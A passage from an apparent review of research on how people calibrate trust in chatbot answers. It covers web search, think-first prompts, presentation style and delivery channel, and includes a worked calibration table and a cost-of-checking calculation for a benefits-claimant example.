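This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that reference links raised trust even when one was bad. The tasks may explain the difference. Kim's participants had to answer questions, so they had a reason to use the sources, whereas Li and Aral's only rated what they read and seldom clicked the links.

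#### Web search beside the chatbot

Many people can now check a chatbot's answer with a web search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues put a search button under each answer, but many people still relied on wrong answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

Searching the web did not improve accuracy, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Search would probably help more with questions that a single official page answers, such as the deadline for a benefit. All participants could search, so the experiment cannot show how much more they would have relied on the chatbot without it.

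People who consulted other AI systems were right more often, so the researchers suggest doing so to check answers. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted other systems more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion rather than from the opinion itself.

In the experiment, people who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Participants who were more confident in their own answers did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right, as did those who knew more about AI, which the researchers measured as familiarity with terms such as "hallucination". Those who knew more about AI did not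 check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. Teaching people such terms might not have the same effect.

#### Prompts to think first

Designers can also delay the AI's answer or ask people to make their own decision before they see it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested such methods on decisions with a right answer. They suit writing tools less well because interrupting the writer before every suggestion would defeat the tool's purpose.

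Deciding first did not stop many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues from giving up correct answers. All of them had committed to an answer and stated their confidence before the adviser argued with them. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. A prompt may therefore work better if it asks people to examine the adviser's argument as well as make an initial guess.

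#### A less human-like presentation

If people trust chatbots because they resemble people, a plainer style should reduce that trust, but probably for right and wrong answers alike. People agreed more with wrong answers from Yazan's warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Agreement with right answers was higher by almost as much, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers found no reliable effect of tone on overall accuracy.

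Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried a more radical change. To make it obvious that GPT-4's output varies by chance, they showed people ten of its answers to the same question at once, which no human adviser would produce. Ratings of trust and human-likeness did not differ reliably from those for a single answer, but with only 19 participants the study could have missed even a large effect.

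In interviews, some participants said that agreement among the ten answers made them more confident. That is reasonable only if the model's errors differ from one answer to the next. One question asked which of three women had an elder brother, and eight of the ten replies printed in the paper began by naming a woman who was the oldest in her family, so the majority answer was wrong.

#### Fitting the remedy to the channel

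Most of these experiments used text on a screen, and the remedies do not transfer easily to other channels. A listener cannot see highlighting or click on a source, so a smart speaker would have to state any uncertainty in words. In the weather experiment by Stokes and colleagues, a hesitant tone of voice did not reliably change trust. A letter can include sources and specific warnings, but it cannot hold back its content until the reader has thought about the question. A word processor could highlight a date it has suggested and show the rule the date came from, which would interrupt the writer only when there was something to check.

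### When AI systems become more accurate

Most of these remedies aim to reduce overtrust. One objection is that AI systems are now accurate enough that trusting them too little does more harm than trusting them too much. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots get wrong, they found that current models could answer most of the questions earlier models had failed.

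The right level of confidence in a channel's answers rises with their accuracy, so a fixed level that was once too high can become too low. The table shows this for someone who is always 85% confident in a channel's answers. The last row is hypothetical.

| Share of answers that are right | Calibration gap at 85% confidence | Largest possible gap | Right answers rejected for each wrong one, if people reject both at the same rate |
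|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 9 points too high | 24 points | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5 points too low | 10 points | 9 |
| 98% | 13 points too low | 2 points | 49 |

If a channel is 98% accurate, people can overtrust it by at most 2 percentage points on average, whatever its voice or logo, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. As accuracy rises, a remedy that makes people equally suspicious of everything becomes harder to justify. At 98% accuracy, it would be worthwhile only if believing an error did at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The objection therefore holds for blanket warnings, but not for remedies that help people tell right answers from errors, since people can then still accept the right answers.

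High confidence also does not mean that checking is pointless. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose missing the deadline would cost the claimant £1,000, and a phone call costs her £5 in time and always settles the matter. She should phone if the chance of error is above 0.5%. With a chatbot that is 98% accurate, she should be 98% confident in the date and still phone. If she only wants to know when the office opens, and a mistake would cost her a £20 trip, the threshold is 25%. She could then rely even on a chatbot that is 76% accurate. An office that wants to avoid needless doubt can therefore limit its warnings to questions where a mistake would be costly.

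When people trust a channel too little, feedback can show them that it works. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the share of people who accepted the always-accurate adviser's answer when they disagreed with it rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth. In the later comparison with human advisers, trust in the AI started so high that the researchers found no reliable increase. Accuracy figures for each topic could also show cautious users which answers they can safely accept.

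Those figures should measure the accuracy of the answers people end up with, which can be much lower than the model's accuracy in tests. Blanchard's review describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The models were older, but a more accurate model would not necessarily close a gap that arose in the exchange between person and machine. A claimant may leave an important detail out of her question, or a smart speaker may read out a time limit but omit the exception. The same model could therefore deserve different levels of trust in a letter, a chat window and a spoken answer, and the office would have to measure its accuracy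 in each.
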